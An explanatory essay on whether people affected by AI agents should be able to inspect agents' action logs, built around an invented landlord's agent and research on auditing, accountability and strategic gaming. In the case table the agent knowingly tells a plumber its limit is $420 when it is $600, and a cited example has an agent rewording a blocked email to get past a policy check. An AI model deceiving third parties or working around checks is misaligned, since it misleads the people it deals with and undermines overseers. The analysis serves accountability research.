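# Should people affected by AI agents be able to inspect the agents' action logs?

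## What an AI agent's action log contains and who is affected by it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by using tools such as email, a web browser or a payment service. Where a chatbot might recommend a flight and leave a person to buy it, an agent searches, compares, fills in the form, pays, and tries again if the payment fails. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, list five traits that distinguish agents: they break a goal into sub-tasks, call outside software, take intermediate steps without asking a person to approve each one, change things in the world (sending an email, writing a file, moving money), and adjust their plan to the results. The EU's AI Act does not define "agent", but it regulates "AI systems", and Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system.

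An AI agent can leave an action log, a time-stamped record of what it did: the tools it called, the messages it sent, the data it read, the approvals it got and the results. The log normally stays with whoever runs the agent or the company that provides it. But the agent's actions also affect people who never chose to use the software. Agents write to strangers, bargain with suppliers and help decide who gets a flat or a job interview. Whether those people should be able to inspect the log depends a good deal on what it contains and which of them is asking.

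The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The deployer runs the agent, and is often the same person. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the agent product. Anyone else the agent's actions affect is an affected party. The term "principal" comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) point out that this law also protects the outsider who deals with an agent, and who needs to know that a principal exists to judge whether to do business with them. They argue that computer science has concentrated on the agent and its user and has developed too little theory about the outsider.

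### The layers of a log

An agent's full trace consists of its action log, its instructions and its reasoning text. The instructions are the system prompt, which the deployer or provider wrote, and the request for the current task. They tend to include price limits and selection rules. The reasoning text is what many models write to work through a task before they act. Neither the instructions nor the reasoning text is an action, so strictly speaking both fall outside the action log.

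The action log proper starts with tool calls. A tool call is a structured request from the model to another piece of software, and a good record keeps both the request and the result. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft set of common field names for such records, includes a sample call to a weather tool with the argument "Paris" and the result "rainy, 57°F". A call to a credit bureau could record a person's debts in the same two fields, so the data an agent reads should count as a separate layer from the fact that it made the call. The log also contains the messages the agent sent, the human approvals (who approved what, and when) and the outcomes, meaning whatever changed, such as a booking, a payment or an error.

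Some designs cut finer. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a recorder whose entries have eight fields each. One field holds the action that the model proposed and another the command that actually ran, which need not match. The others hold:

- the verdict of any automatic policy check;
- the human approval, with the approver's identity and the prompt that the approver saw;
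- the effects;
- the sources consulted;
- the version of the code;
- where one agent hands work to another, who asked whom.

The recorder deliberately leaves out reasoning text. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that such text varies between models and versions, raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and may fall under contract terms that forbid logging it. The research tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records far more: the system prompt, the model's full input at each call, every tool definition and tool call, and every change to the agent's memory or to a file. A researcher can then look up what input the agent received instead of guessing from the output.

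The deployer may not even hold the reasoning layer in readable form. Anthropic tells developers in its documentation that its Claude models show them only a summary of the reasoning and return the full text encrypted. A deployer who uses such a model has no readable copy of the raw reasoning to share, even if it wants to.

Other layers of the log are missing for more ordinary reasons. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions it acted under. OpenTelemetry makes recording instructions and message content optional, and warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. There is also no settled standard to follow, since ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, was still a final draft in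 June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026).

These gaps matter for the argument over access because a right to inspect a log is only as useful as what the log records. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe a log that lists a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor learns little beyond the fact that the call happened. In their other example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent retries with altered wording, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log holds only the final email, nobody can tell whether the agent complied from the start or tried to get around a rule. Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries there are.

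### A landlord's agent

The following case is invented but needs no unusual technology. A landlord asks an AI agent to let a flat at $1,450 a month and to get a leak in its bathroom fixed. The landlord is both the principal and the deployer, and the software company that sells the agent is the provider. In one morning, the agent turns down a rental applicant, haggles with a plumber, and emails a neighbour by mistake. The table gives the agent's full trace, somewhat tidied.

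| No. | Time | Layer | What the entry holds | Who outside already sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Instructions | "Let flat 3 at $1,450. Tenants need three times the rent in income and no evictions. Get the leak fixed. Pay up to $600." | Nobody |
| 2 | 09:02 | Tool call | Login to a tenant-screening website, with the landlord's password, "maple-4471" | The screening company sees a login |
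| 3 | 09:03 | Data read | Report on the applicant: income $4,700 a month, one eviction filing | The screening company |
| 4 | 09:03 | Data read | Report on a rival applicant: income $6,900 a month, no eviction filings | The screening company |
| 5 | 09:04 | Reasoning text | "Both pass on income. The filing rules out the first. Recommend the second." | Nobody |
| 6 | 09:20 | Human approval | Landlord taps "approve" four seconds after a one-line summary appears | Nobody |
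| 7 | 09:21 | Message sent | Refusal letter, naming the applicant, goes to a neighbour with the same surname | The neighbour |
| 8 | 09:26 | Message sent | Same letter goes to the applicant; it gives no reason | The applicant |
| 9 | 10:06 | Reasoning text | "Plumber quotes $540. Limit is $600. Say $420 is the most we can pay." | Nobody |
| 10 | 10:07 | Message sent | To the plumber: "$420 is the most the landlord can pay." | The plumber |
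| 11 | 10:31 | Outcome | Plumber comes down to $480; agent accepts and books Thursday | The plumber |

One fact is nowhere in the table. The eviction filing belongs to a stranger who has the same name as the applicant.

Three items in this record could do obvious damage if they got out: the price limit in entry 1, the password in entry 2, and the rival's income in entry 4. They appear within a line or two of material that an outsider might fairly want. The applicant would want entry 3, because it is wrong, and perhaps entry 6, because the review took only four seconds. The plumber would be interested in entry 9, which shows that the agent's "most" was untrue. Entry 7 concerns both the neighbour, who received the letter, and the applicant, who is its subject.

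### What outsiders can see from their own side

Each outside party already has some record of the agent's actions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company that runs an agent and serves it to users can generally see all the agent's outputs, while an outside service sees only the part that reached it. (The paper calls that company the "deployer"; in the landlord's case it would be the provider.) The plumber has the full text of the negotiation, and the neighbour has an email. The screening company's web server log shows a login and two requests for reports, with times and a network address, but not why the landlord wanted the reports.

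If the agent runs on the landlord's own laptop, there may be no intermediary company with a copy of its log. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of a Chinese identity scheme for agents, assumes this kind of set-up and observes that the services an agent calls are then the parties able to monitor it. In the landlord's case, the screening company would be the outside party best able to observe the refusal, more so than the person refused.

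Outsiders, then, mostly see the message, the offer or the visit. They don't see the instructions, reasoning or approval behind it, or any data except what an outsider supplied. They may not even know that there is a log to ask for, because they may not know that they dealt with an agent. Nannini and colleagues note that the recipient of an agent's email may have no idea that an AI system was involved.

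### Decision subjects, counterparties and recipients

The applicant is a decision subject, an affected party about whom an agent makes or helps make a decision. Decision subjects are usually individuals, but a small firm applying for a loan is also one. They typically want to see the log so they can correct errors. The applicant, for example, can't dispute an eviction filing without knowing that it was in the report.

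The plumber is a counterparty, an affected party that deals or bargains with the agent. Counterparties are often businesses, from sole traders to national chains with agents of their own, and they want to know whether the other side is telling the truth and has authority to make the deal. They also stand to profit from the log in a way the applicant doesn't, because a plumber who reads entry 1 before replying would have good reason to hold out for more than $480.

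The neighbour is a recipient, an affected party who gets a message or other output from the agent. The neighbour only wants to know why they received it, what information the sender holds about them, and whom to tell about it.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for agents, gives a reason to treat these groups differently. Markets can discipline agents only where people can choose whom they deal with. A counterparty can refuse to bargain with an agent that offers no assurances, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, or a neighbour whose property a drone damages, has no such choice. By that reasoning, the plumber can protect himself to some degree, but the neighbour can't. The applicant falls somewhere between them, able in principle to rent elsewhere but with little choice in a tight market.

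The categories overlap. An applicant who bargains over the rent is both a decision subject and a counterparty. Nannini and colleagues add the audience of a post that an agent publishes and the holder of an account that an agent changes through another company's software. They warn that identifying everyone affected is hard when a business agent has broad access to tools. The rival applicant who got the flat is also a decision subject, and would like entry 4 to stay private. So the interests against disclosure include other outsiders' as well as the landlord's.

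Published work on agents discusses effects on third parties more often than it describes ways for those people to challenge an agent's actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agent systems, most of them research papers. Of these, 37 clearly described traces or monitoring, and 30 clearly described effects on third parties. Only one clearly described a way for someone to challenge an action and get it reviewed, and it was a paper on contestable AI in general that described no working agent. The sample was hand-picked, one person did most of the coding, and a system may have controls that its documentation omits, so the figures can't show how many systems lack such a route.

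### Forms of access, from least to most

"Access to the log" can mean anything from a single sentence to an investigation. In rough order:

1. Notice that an agent acted. A line at the foot of the refusal letter tells the applicant that an AI agent wrote it on the landlord's behalf.
2. A receipt. The neighbour gets a short record of the one action that touched them: an email went to this address at 09:21, this landlord is responsible, quote this number to complain.
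3. A statement of reasons. The landlord tells the applicant that the refusal rested on an eviction filing in a screening report, and names the screening company.
4. An extract. The applicant gets the part of the log that concerns them, with the rest removed.
5. The full trace. The applicant gets all eleven entries, including the password.
6. Inspection by an independent body. A regulator, court expert or auditor reads the full trace, can question the landlord and the provider, and can compare this refusal with others.

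The landlord's side writes the notice, receipt or statement of reasons, and the outsider has to take it on trust. An extract is part of the record itself, but the outsider still has to trust whoever selected it. Inspection, the last rung of this ladder, reaches deepest into the record, yet the applicant may get to read only a finding.

Opinions differ on how much of the record an outsider needs to see. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that affected third parties may need only the action that involved them, the authority that the agent claimed, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get the matter corrected. They add that every account of an action should carry the same action number as the underlying record, so that later explanations stay tied to the event. These details would serve the neighbour well but would do less for the applicant, who needs to see the faulty data as well as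 the decision. *Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on who controls the technical standards for agents, proposes much broader access. It argues that outside parties, including public bodies, should be able to read an agent's tool calls and data flows, because a challenge to the way an agent works would have to rest on that record.

### Who, what, when and through whom

It makes more sense to ask who should see which parts of the log, when, and through what channel than to ask for a single yes or no on access. A single answer would have to cover people as different as an applicant and a plumber, contents as different as an eviction filing and a password, and requests made during a negotiation as well as a year after it.

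The case for disclosing even a single log entry depends on who is asking. The $600 limit is of no use to the neighbour but worth up to $120 to the plumber, who settled for that much less than the limit. Organisations and individuals also have different resources. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) sorts the people who challenge AI systems into types that range from affected individuals acting alone, usually with little money or support, through individuals backed by a public-interest group, to companies, trade bodies and regulators. A national plumbing chain could assign staff to read logs, while the applicant might have only an evening to do it.

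Disclosing a log involves choosing which layers to show and in how much detail. Chan and colleagues distinguish the granularity of access from its quantity. Granularity is whether records come as summary statistics, with names removed, or in identifiable form. Quantity is whether a reader gets all the records, only those that match an approved search, or only particular ones requested for a compelling reason. As a rule of thumb, they suggest giving the minimum access that a legitimate purpose requires. The applicant might then see all of entry 3 and none of entry 4. A housing regulator who suspects discrimination would need both entries and several hundred similar ones.

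The value of a log entry changes over time. The price limit is most sensitive between 10:06 and 10:31, during the bargaining, and much less sensitive afterwards unless the landlord hires the same plumber again. The eviction filing, by contrast, is most useful to the applicant before the rival signs the lease. A copy that arrives six months later may help only with the next flat. Outsiders can also use a right to inspect the log after the fact only if somebody has kept it.

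The plumber could seek information from the log through the landlord, the provider, or an intermediary. Asking the landlord is easy, but it leaves the landlord in control of evidence for a complaint against them. The provider may hold a fuller record, but it has an incentive to please the landlord, who is its paying customer. For investigations of particular users, Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiable records could be released after a showing of compelling need, approval by a third-party adjudicator, or both. Such an adjudicator could confirm to the plumber that the agent misstated the landlord's limit without revealing the limit.

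## Arguments over whether outsiders are owed the record

The moral case for access is easiest to test as a short argument in numbered steps. For the rental applicant, whom the landlord's agent turned down over a stranger's eviction filing, it runs like this:

1. The landlord, through the agent, made a decision that matters a great deal to the applicant.
2. Anyone who makes such a decision about another person owes that person a justification on request.
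3. A justification is worth little to someone who has no way to check it.
4. The applicant can check it only against the record of what the agent did.
5. So the landlord owes the applicant access to that record, or at least to the part about them.

The argument's first step is hard to deny when the person affected is looking for a home. It is weaker for the plumber, who gave up at most $120 that he never knew about, and weaker still for the neighbour, who opened someone else's letter. The argument also leaves out the burden disclosure would place on the landlord, and much of the opposition starts from that burden.

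### Who has to answer to whom

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. This is narrower than the common use of the word for almost anything good about an institution. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about public authority in the European Union, and he counts courts, parliaments, audit offices and even journalists as forums. A forum need not have appointed the actor or punish anybody itself. Ombudsmen in many countries, for example, have no formal power to impose sanctions but can be very effective at getting people redress.

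On this definition, showing somebody a record is not enough for accountability, because the landlord could email the applicant the screening report and then ignore every question about it. A tribunal that reads the log, questions the landlord and can order a remedy meets the definition even if the applicant never sees the log. Bovens's account is therefore a good reason for some questioner to see the record, but it does not settle whether that questioner should be the person affected. It also describes what a duty to answer involves without establishing who has one.

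*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), which applies ideas about accountability to AI agents, cites two definitions that conflict on who may demand an account. Lindberg, writing on political and financial accountability, describes one party giving another the power to decide. The first party may then demand a justification and, if necessary, take the power back. The applicant never gave the landlord any power, so has no standing to ask under this definition, which would exclude nearly every outsider to an agent's dealings. Emanuel and Emanuel, writing on health care, require only that the party asking "has an interest in the actions". The applicant has one, but so do the plumber, the neighbour, the rival applicant and perhaps many others on the street, so this definition would include nearly every outsider.

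Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, offer a test between these two positions, which is whether a person has standing, a recognised position from which to demand an answer. In their example, the head of a research group has an AI agent that sorts her mail, drafts replies and declines meetings. Over time it declines so many of a student's requests that the student loses supervision, and it forwards a colleague's unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. The student and the colleague both have standing because supervising students and keeping confidences were already part of the group head's role. Someone who merely disliked the tone of the agent's emails would find it harder to show standing.

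Baum and colleagues describe this relationship using terms from Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century American legal theorist. A "power" is the ability to change someone else's duties. A "liability" is the position of the person whose duties can be changed, and has nothing to do with paying damages. For instance, someone who receives an offer to sell them a car has a power over the seller, because accepting the offer gives the seller a duty to hand over the car. The student has a similar power over the group head, who has a duty to respond once the student demands a justification.

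The group head has this liability even if she did nothing wrong. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't answer for a harm they had no chance to foresee. Baum and colleagues reply that she could have taken precautions against that kind of harm earlier, when she set the agent's instructions and reviewed its work. They separate answering from blame. She could answer by justifying what the agent did, excusing it, denying that the agent caused the harm, showing that it lay outside her role, or apologising. By this argument, the landlord in the flat example can't refuse to answer by saying that the agent did it and the landlord never looked.

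Baum and colleagues limit the theory to a single human principal, so applying it to a letting company would require a further argument. The theory's implications also depend heavily on what a role includes. A landlord's role plausibly includes treating applicants fairly and keeping their details private, but it is much harder to argue that it includes a duty to protect a plumber's profit margin.

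### From an answer to the record

Even if the landlord owes the applicant an answer, Baum and colleagues' further claim is shakier. They hold that people with standing should be able to read the record of the agent's conduct, because otherwise they cannot use their power to demand an answer. But the applicant can demand a justification with only the refusal letter. Baum and colleagues also maintain that the student deserves an answer even when nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed. If an answer can exist without the record, a right to an answer does not automatically include a right to the record.

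The record lets the applicant check the landlord's answer. Suppose the landlord, embarrassed by the eviction filing, replies that the applicant's income was too low. Entry 3 of the log gives the income as $4,700 a month, and entry 1 requires three times the rent, or $4,350. Seeing that the excuse is false takes both numbers. The applicant already knows their own income, so they need only the line of the instructions that sets the income requirement, not the repair budget in the same entry.

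In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) made the practical case for records long before today's AI agents existed. She examined American government software that decided matters such as welfare claims, sometimes wrongly because programmers had encoded the rules incorrectly. Colorado's benefits system, for example, applied unlawful income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Citron proposed that every such system generate an audit trail showing the facts and rules behind each "mini-decision" and who had entered the facts. Agencies could then give people the real reasons for decisions, and courts could review them. She also hoped that a detailed trail would make hearing officers less inclined to assume that the computer was right. She argued that most of the cost would come from building the feature at the start.

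Citron and Ryan Calo returned to the same period in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020). They recount how systems cut off people's benefits without explanation, and how hard those decisions were to challenge because there was no audit trail showing the reason. This supports keeping a log even if the person affected never reads it, because without one even an honest official can't give the true reason.

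Citron's argument supports less than the applicant wants. In her scheme, the agency uses the audit trail to write its notice, and the individual gets the reasons but not the trail itself. Her claim also rests on due process, which the constitution requires of governments but not of ordinary private landlords. Citron and Pasquale (2014) extended the idea of notice backed by audit trails to systems that score people, but a duty on private parties still needs its own moral basis.

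In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh tries to justify such a right from a general account of rights. On this account, a right must protect a weighty and widespread interest against a real threat, be necessary for that purpose, and impose a burden that is tolerable to everyone. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which covers having your interests heard when an institution makes its rules, being able to plan around those rules, and getting mistakes corrected. People need these abilities in hierarchical institutions that they can't realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute goods people need to live a decent life. A screening company that most landlords in a city rely on might well qualify, but a landlord with a single flat probably wouldn't.

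Vredenburgh explicitly says that the right she defends doesn't cover how a particular decision was made. She borrows three kinds of transparency from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. Functional transparency is knowledge of the general rules that turn inputs into outputs, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules, and run transparency is knowledge of how the program produced one output on one occasion. An agent's log supports run transparency. Vredenburgh asks only for the general rules, the reasons behind them, and free experts to help people use them. She argues that requiring more would burden decision-makers too much. Her best example is an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments. It treated yearly income as if people had earned it evenly across the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to seasonal workers. Once the public knew the method,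 people could contest their notices without a record of what the system had done in their own case.

That worked because the workers already knew what they had earned and when. But from the rule "no evictions", the applicant could learn only that something had gone wrong, not where the false information came from or whose eviction it was. To get it corrected, they need the contents of entry 3 and the name of the screening company. So Vredenburgh's argument for access to rules and reasons also supports access to the log when the error lies in data that somebody else supplied, but only to that data. She leaves some room for this by allowing that people may need more personalised explanations where correcting individual mistakes matters more.

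In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg consider several versions of the weaker right to an explanation, including a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, and argue that in most cases no such right exists. If they are correct, the second step of the argument for access fails for many decisions, and outsiders would have to rely on whatever the law gives them.

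Other writers think that reasons are enough. Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) is about whether people regard an AI system's power over them as rightful. Abiri argues that this requires reasons people can follow and a credible review, but not the ability to dissect every output, and that short plain-language letters would do for many decisions with serious consequences. But people can accept a decision that is wrong. Abiri cites research showing that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when an authority gives an intelligible explanation. A courteous letter about insufficient income could therefore make an applicant whose income was sufficient more willing to accept a refusal.

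The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, part of a set of AI principles from an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, says that people adversely affected by an AI system's output should get enough information to challenge it. The accompanying notes suggest providing the main factors in the decision, the data or logic behind the specific outcome, or the reason similar-looking cases came out differently. They say that transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, and warn that explanations can harm accuracy, privacy and security and place a heavy burden on small firms.

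The standard of "enough to challenge it" is sensible, but it requires the landlord to decide what the applicant needs before anyone knows what went wrong. The person who writes a statement of reasons believes the decision was correct and will tend to leave out whatever they had no reason to doubt. A landlord who thinks the eviction filing is the applicant's may not mention the middle name or old address on the report, which could show that the filing belongs to a stranger. This seems to be the best argument for giving decision subjects part of the record itself as well as a summary.

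### Private instructions and private notes

Opponents of access can fairly ask why records that a human clerk would keep private should be open to outsiders when software does the same work. A landlord who sent a clerk to negotiate with a plumber wouldn't expect the clerk to hand over a note reading "pay up to $600", and a clerk who compared two applicants wouldn't normally show either of them her notes. A principal's plans are private, and people can't delegate work properly if they have to write every instruction for outsiders to read.

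Another worry is that openness may make people less honest. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* develops an argument by the philosopher Onora O'Neill that transparency pushes people to conceal their actual reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen is writing about public oversight of experts, which is very different from a plumber reading one log. But the same pressure could affect anyone who writes instructions for an agent and knows that strangers may read them.

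Under the law of agency, an outsider's protection depends largely on what they know about the principal, the party the agent acts for. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) distinguishes three situations. If the outsider knows that the agent acts for someone and who that is, the principal is disclosed, and an authorised contract is between the outsider and the principal only. If the outsider knows that there is a principal but not who it is, the principal is unidentified, and the outsider can't judge whether the principal is able to pay. If the outsider doesn't know that the agent acts for anyone, the principal is undisclosed. In the last two situations, the law makes the agent a party to the contract too, so the outsider can sue the agent.

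These rules give the plumber a name or someone to sue, but not the landlord's instructions. Agency law protects outsiders in another way, by putting the risk of secret instructions on the people who gave them while letting the instructions stay private. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal who lets an agent look authorised, for example through a job title or company email signature, may have to honour a deal the agent had no permission to make. An agent also gives an implied warranty of authority, so an outsider who loses money because the agent overstepped can sue the agent. Riedl and Desai conclude that the outsider does not have to verify the agent's authority. If a human clerk who appeared to have authority had accepted a quote of $700, the plumber might well be able to hold the landlord to it without ever learning that the limit was $600.

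### Whether software changes the comparison

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus among scholars that AI agents are not agents in this legal sense, and it uses agency law only as a way of thinking about them. The comparison with a human clerk is therefore an analogy, and it may not hold where the software differs from the clerk.

Human agents keep within their authority partly because they can be penalised for exceeding it, and Riedl and Desai point out that software faces no such penalty. A program with no assets can't pay damages for breaching a warranty of authority. If the landlord's agent had booked the plumber without naming anyone and then cancelled, the plumber would have had no clerk to sue in the landlord's place. Riedl and Desai give the example of bots that book restaurant tables to resell them. If no one turns up, the restaurant loses money and has nobody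 to pursue. Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to disclose whom they act for, as part of being honest, and suggest that courts may one day hold developers liable if they don't.

This matters less in online shopping, because a seller's system requires a card or an account before it completes a sale. Riedl and Desai see the problem in dealings where an agent can make promises or negotiate before any such check. The plumber's case was of this kind. So the lack of penalties is a reason to disclose more about software agents than about human ones, but it supports disclosing the principal's identity rather than the agent's log.

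A public register could also deal with questions about an agent's authority better than a log. *How to Count AIs* proposes a register that would record exactly what each agent may do, including which assets it may trade, up to what sum, in which market and until what date. A counterparty could check a proposed deal against the register on the spot, and a deal outside the agent's permissions would fail, much as a card payment fails above the credit limit. The counterparty would no longer need to know what anyone told the agent in private. But if the landlord registered $600 as the ceiling, the plumber could look it up and hold out for that amount. The landlord would have to register a sum well above the price they hoped to pay, so that the register showed the agent's authority without revealing the landlord's negotiating strategy.

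Software is also harder to question than a clerk. An employer can ask a clerk why she turned someone down, and a court can question her under oath. Baum and colleagues observe that managers rely on this kind of conversation to check a subordinate's understanding, but can't reliably have it with an AI agent. The log then has to provide some of the evidence that the clerk's testimony would have provided. This is a strong reason to keep the log and let an investigator read it, and perhaps the most important way the comparison with humans favours more disclosure. But a clerk ordinarily gives her testimony to an employer or a court, not directly to every disappointed applicant, so the analogy supports disclosing the log by the same route.

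Finally, an agent's log may already exist, whereas most of a clerk's reasoning was never written down. Vredenburgh argues that the duty to explain should be at least as strict for algorithms as for people, partly because explanations of algorithms are easier to produce. That ease removes one objection to disclosure, but it doesn't create a duty on its own. If it did, anyone who recorded their phone calls would owe copies to everyone they had discussed.

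### Seeing the record and being able to act on it

Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) challenges the argument for access by rejecting the assumption that seeing inside a system means understanding it, and that understanding it means being able to govern it. Several of the ten limits of transparency it lists apply directly to logs. Disclosure can leave power where it was, and people may become more cynical if they see bad practice continue. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find and interpret the evidence. An organisation can hide an important page by releasing everything, as when it answers a records request with hundreds of reams of paper. Kemper and Kolkman's *Transparent to whom?* (2019) similarly argues that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience.

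The applicant might get the log on a Friday evening, work out by Sunday that the eviction filing belongs to someone else, and write to the landlord on Monday. By then the landlord could have signed a lease with the rival and might not reply, so the applicant would learn exactly how they lost the flat only after it was gone.

Supporters of access can accept all of this but add the condition that the record must come with a way to get the decision corrected. That could mean a named person with the authority to change the outcome, a deadline for a reply, and somewhere to go if no reply comes. Vredenburgh argues that explanations and appeals depend on each other, because an explanation can't overturn a refusal of benefits without an appeals process, and an appeals process does little for people who can't tell whether they should appeal. Baum and colleagues likewise say that a readable record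 isn't enough to let people contest a decision, since they also need recognised standing and the resources to use it.

A little historical evidence suggests that formal channels for challenging a technology's decisions are valuable. *Agentic AI* compares ad blockers, recommender systems, automated financial advisers and spam filters, four older technologies that acted on people's behalf. They served their users' interests for longer where institutions kept such channels. With spam filters, inboxes got much better, but the organised capacity to challenge filtering decisions collapsed. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it covers only four cases and concerns the technologies' users more than outsiders.

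The reply to Ananny and Crawford succeeds, but it changes the argument for access. If access matters because it helps the applicant get a decision corrected, someone else could read the log on the applicant's behalf. An ombudsman who can see the full log and order a fresh decision may help the applicant more than a copy of the log alone would. To complain, the applicant still needs to know the reason for the refusal and the data behind it.

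### What each kind of outsider can claim

Decision subjects have the best claim to part of the record. They have serious interests at stake, the decision-maker is often responsible for treating them fairly, and the mistake that decided their case may be in data they have never seen. Statutes already require reasons for some decisions about credit and work, and others entitle people to copies of their personal data, but the moral argument goes further than those statutes. It supports showing the applicant the reason, the rule the agent applied and everything in entry 3, but not the rival's income. The OECD's suggestion of explaining why similar cases came out differently needs care, because any comparison with the successful applicant reveals something about that person.

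Entry 6, the landlord's four-second approval, is more useful to a reviewer than to the applicant. Citron wanted hearing officers to explain in detail how far they had relied on a computer's findings, because people tend to defer to such findings. The short approval time is good evidence of that deference, but the applicant couldn't tell from it alone whether the refusal was wrong.

Counterparties can claim a right to know whom they are dealing with, whether the agent may make the deal, and who will pay if it goes wrong. They can learn all of this without the log, and seeing the record during a negotiation would give them a bargaining advantage. The plumber has a complaint about the false "most", but a human haggler might have told him the same thing, and a neutral reader could confirm the falsehood if it mattered in a dispute. Some counterparties are much more dependent than he is. Vredenburgh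 mentions platforms that automatically remove workers whose ratings drop too low. A driver who negotiates pay with such a platform's agent is formally a counterparty, but needs an explanation as much as any applicant does.

The neighbour, as a recipient, needs little more than a receipt, since there was no decision about the neighbour to justify. The stray letter matters more to the applicant, because a stranger has now read that the application was refused. But the applicant can't demand an explanation of entry 7 without knowing that the letter went astray, which is a weakness in any right that begins with a demand. Unless the neighbour mentions the letter, the landlord would have to volunteer the information.

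## Models of gaming, bargaining and defensive record-keeping

A right to inspect logs would change people's behaviour before anyone used it. A rental applicant who knew the landlord's rules might embellish an application to fit them. A plumber who knew the landlord's price limit would hold out for it, and a landlord who expected strangers to read the log might stop keeping one. Simple models show what each of these reactions depends on, but not how common it is.

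### Gaming a published rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces a two-player model of gaming with an example from school admissions. Children with more books at home tend to do better at school, but if a school admitted pupils by counting books, parents could stock their homes with unread ones.

The decision-maker moves first and publishes a rule, f, that accepts some people and refuses others. Each person has true features x and can change them to y at a cost c(x, y). If acceptance is worth V, a person whom f would refuse finds the lowest-cost y that f accepts and changes to it only if c(x, y) < V. The decision-maker knows these costs and can predict how people will respond, so it picks the f most likely to give people the result their true features deserve, even though it will see only the features people have after any changes.

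Suppose a large letting company's agent scores rental applicants out of 100, and people who would honestly score 60 or more make reliable tenants. Acceptance is worth 10 units to an applicant, and each extra point takes 2 units of money or effort. If the pass mark is 60, anyone less than 5 points short will game the score, because gaining the missing points takes less than 10 units. The company can respond by raising the pass mark to 65.

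| Honest score | Reliable tenant? | Pass mark 60 | Pass mark 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 or less | No | Fails | Fails |
| 56, 57, 58, 59 | No | Pays 8, 6, 4 or 2 and passes | Fails |
| 60 | Yes | Passes free | Fails, since passing would cost 10 |
| 61, 62, 63, 64 | Yes | Passes free | Pays 8, 6, 4 or 2 and passes |
| 65 or more | Yes | Passes free | Passes free |

The higher mark of 65 keeps out the unreliable applicants, who no longer spend anything on gaming. Reliable applicants with scores from 61 to 64 now have to buy points they shouldn't need, and the one at 60 loses the flat. With one person at each score, applicants spend 20 in total on gaming under either mark, but at 65 the reliable applicants spend all of it. If scores were whole numbers, a mark of 64 would sort everybody correctly, but reliable applicants would still spend the 20.

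In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the "social burden" as the average cost that deserving people would have to bear to be accepted. For the five people scoring 60 to 64, it goes from zero to 6 when the mark rises to 65. Under fairly general assumptions about costs, they prove that a decision-maker who adjusts for gaming can't gain accuracy without increasing this burden. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. If each point cost poorer applicants 4 instead of 2, the mark of 65 would shut out reliable poorer tenants scoring 60, 61 and 62.

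This is a real argument for secrecy. If nobody could work out the rule, the company could leave the mark at 60, applicants would pay nothing, and every decision would be right. Hardt and colleagues accept that some rules may need secrecy to work well, but don't consider it a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) simulated people who could watch a fixed hidden rule's decisions. Within 100 observations, the rule was no more accurate than if they had known it exactly. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) proves that when people respond to a weighted average of past rules, hiding the rule can even increase the decision-maker's mistakes.

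Partial disclosure may do better than publishing everything or publishing nothing. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) studies a decision-maker who leaves people unsure which of several possible rules applies. On artificial data, accuracy was 88.4% with full disclosure, 94.5% with two possible rules, and 99.2% with three, which also imposed very little social burden. Real applicants may not reason as neatly as the simulated ones.

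### When effort is not gaming

The letting company example assumes that every extra point is fake. But people can also respond to a rule by improving, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) point out in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* In their main example, a teacher grades a test and some homework. Students can study, which helps with both, or cheat on the test and copy homework answers from the internet.

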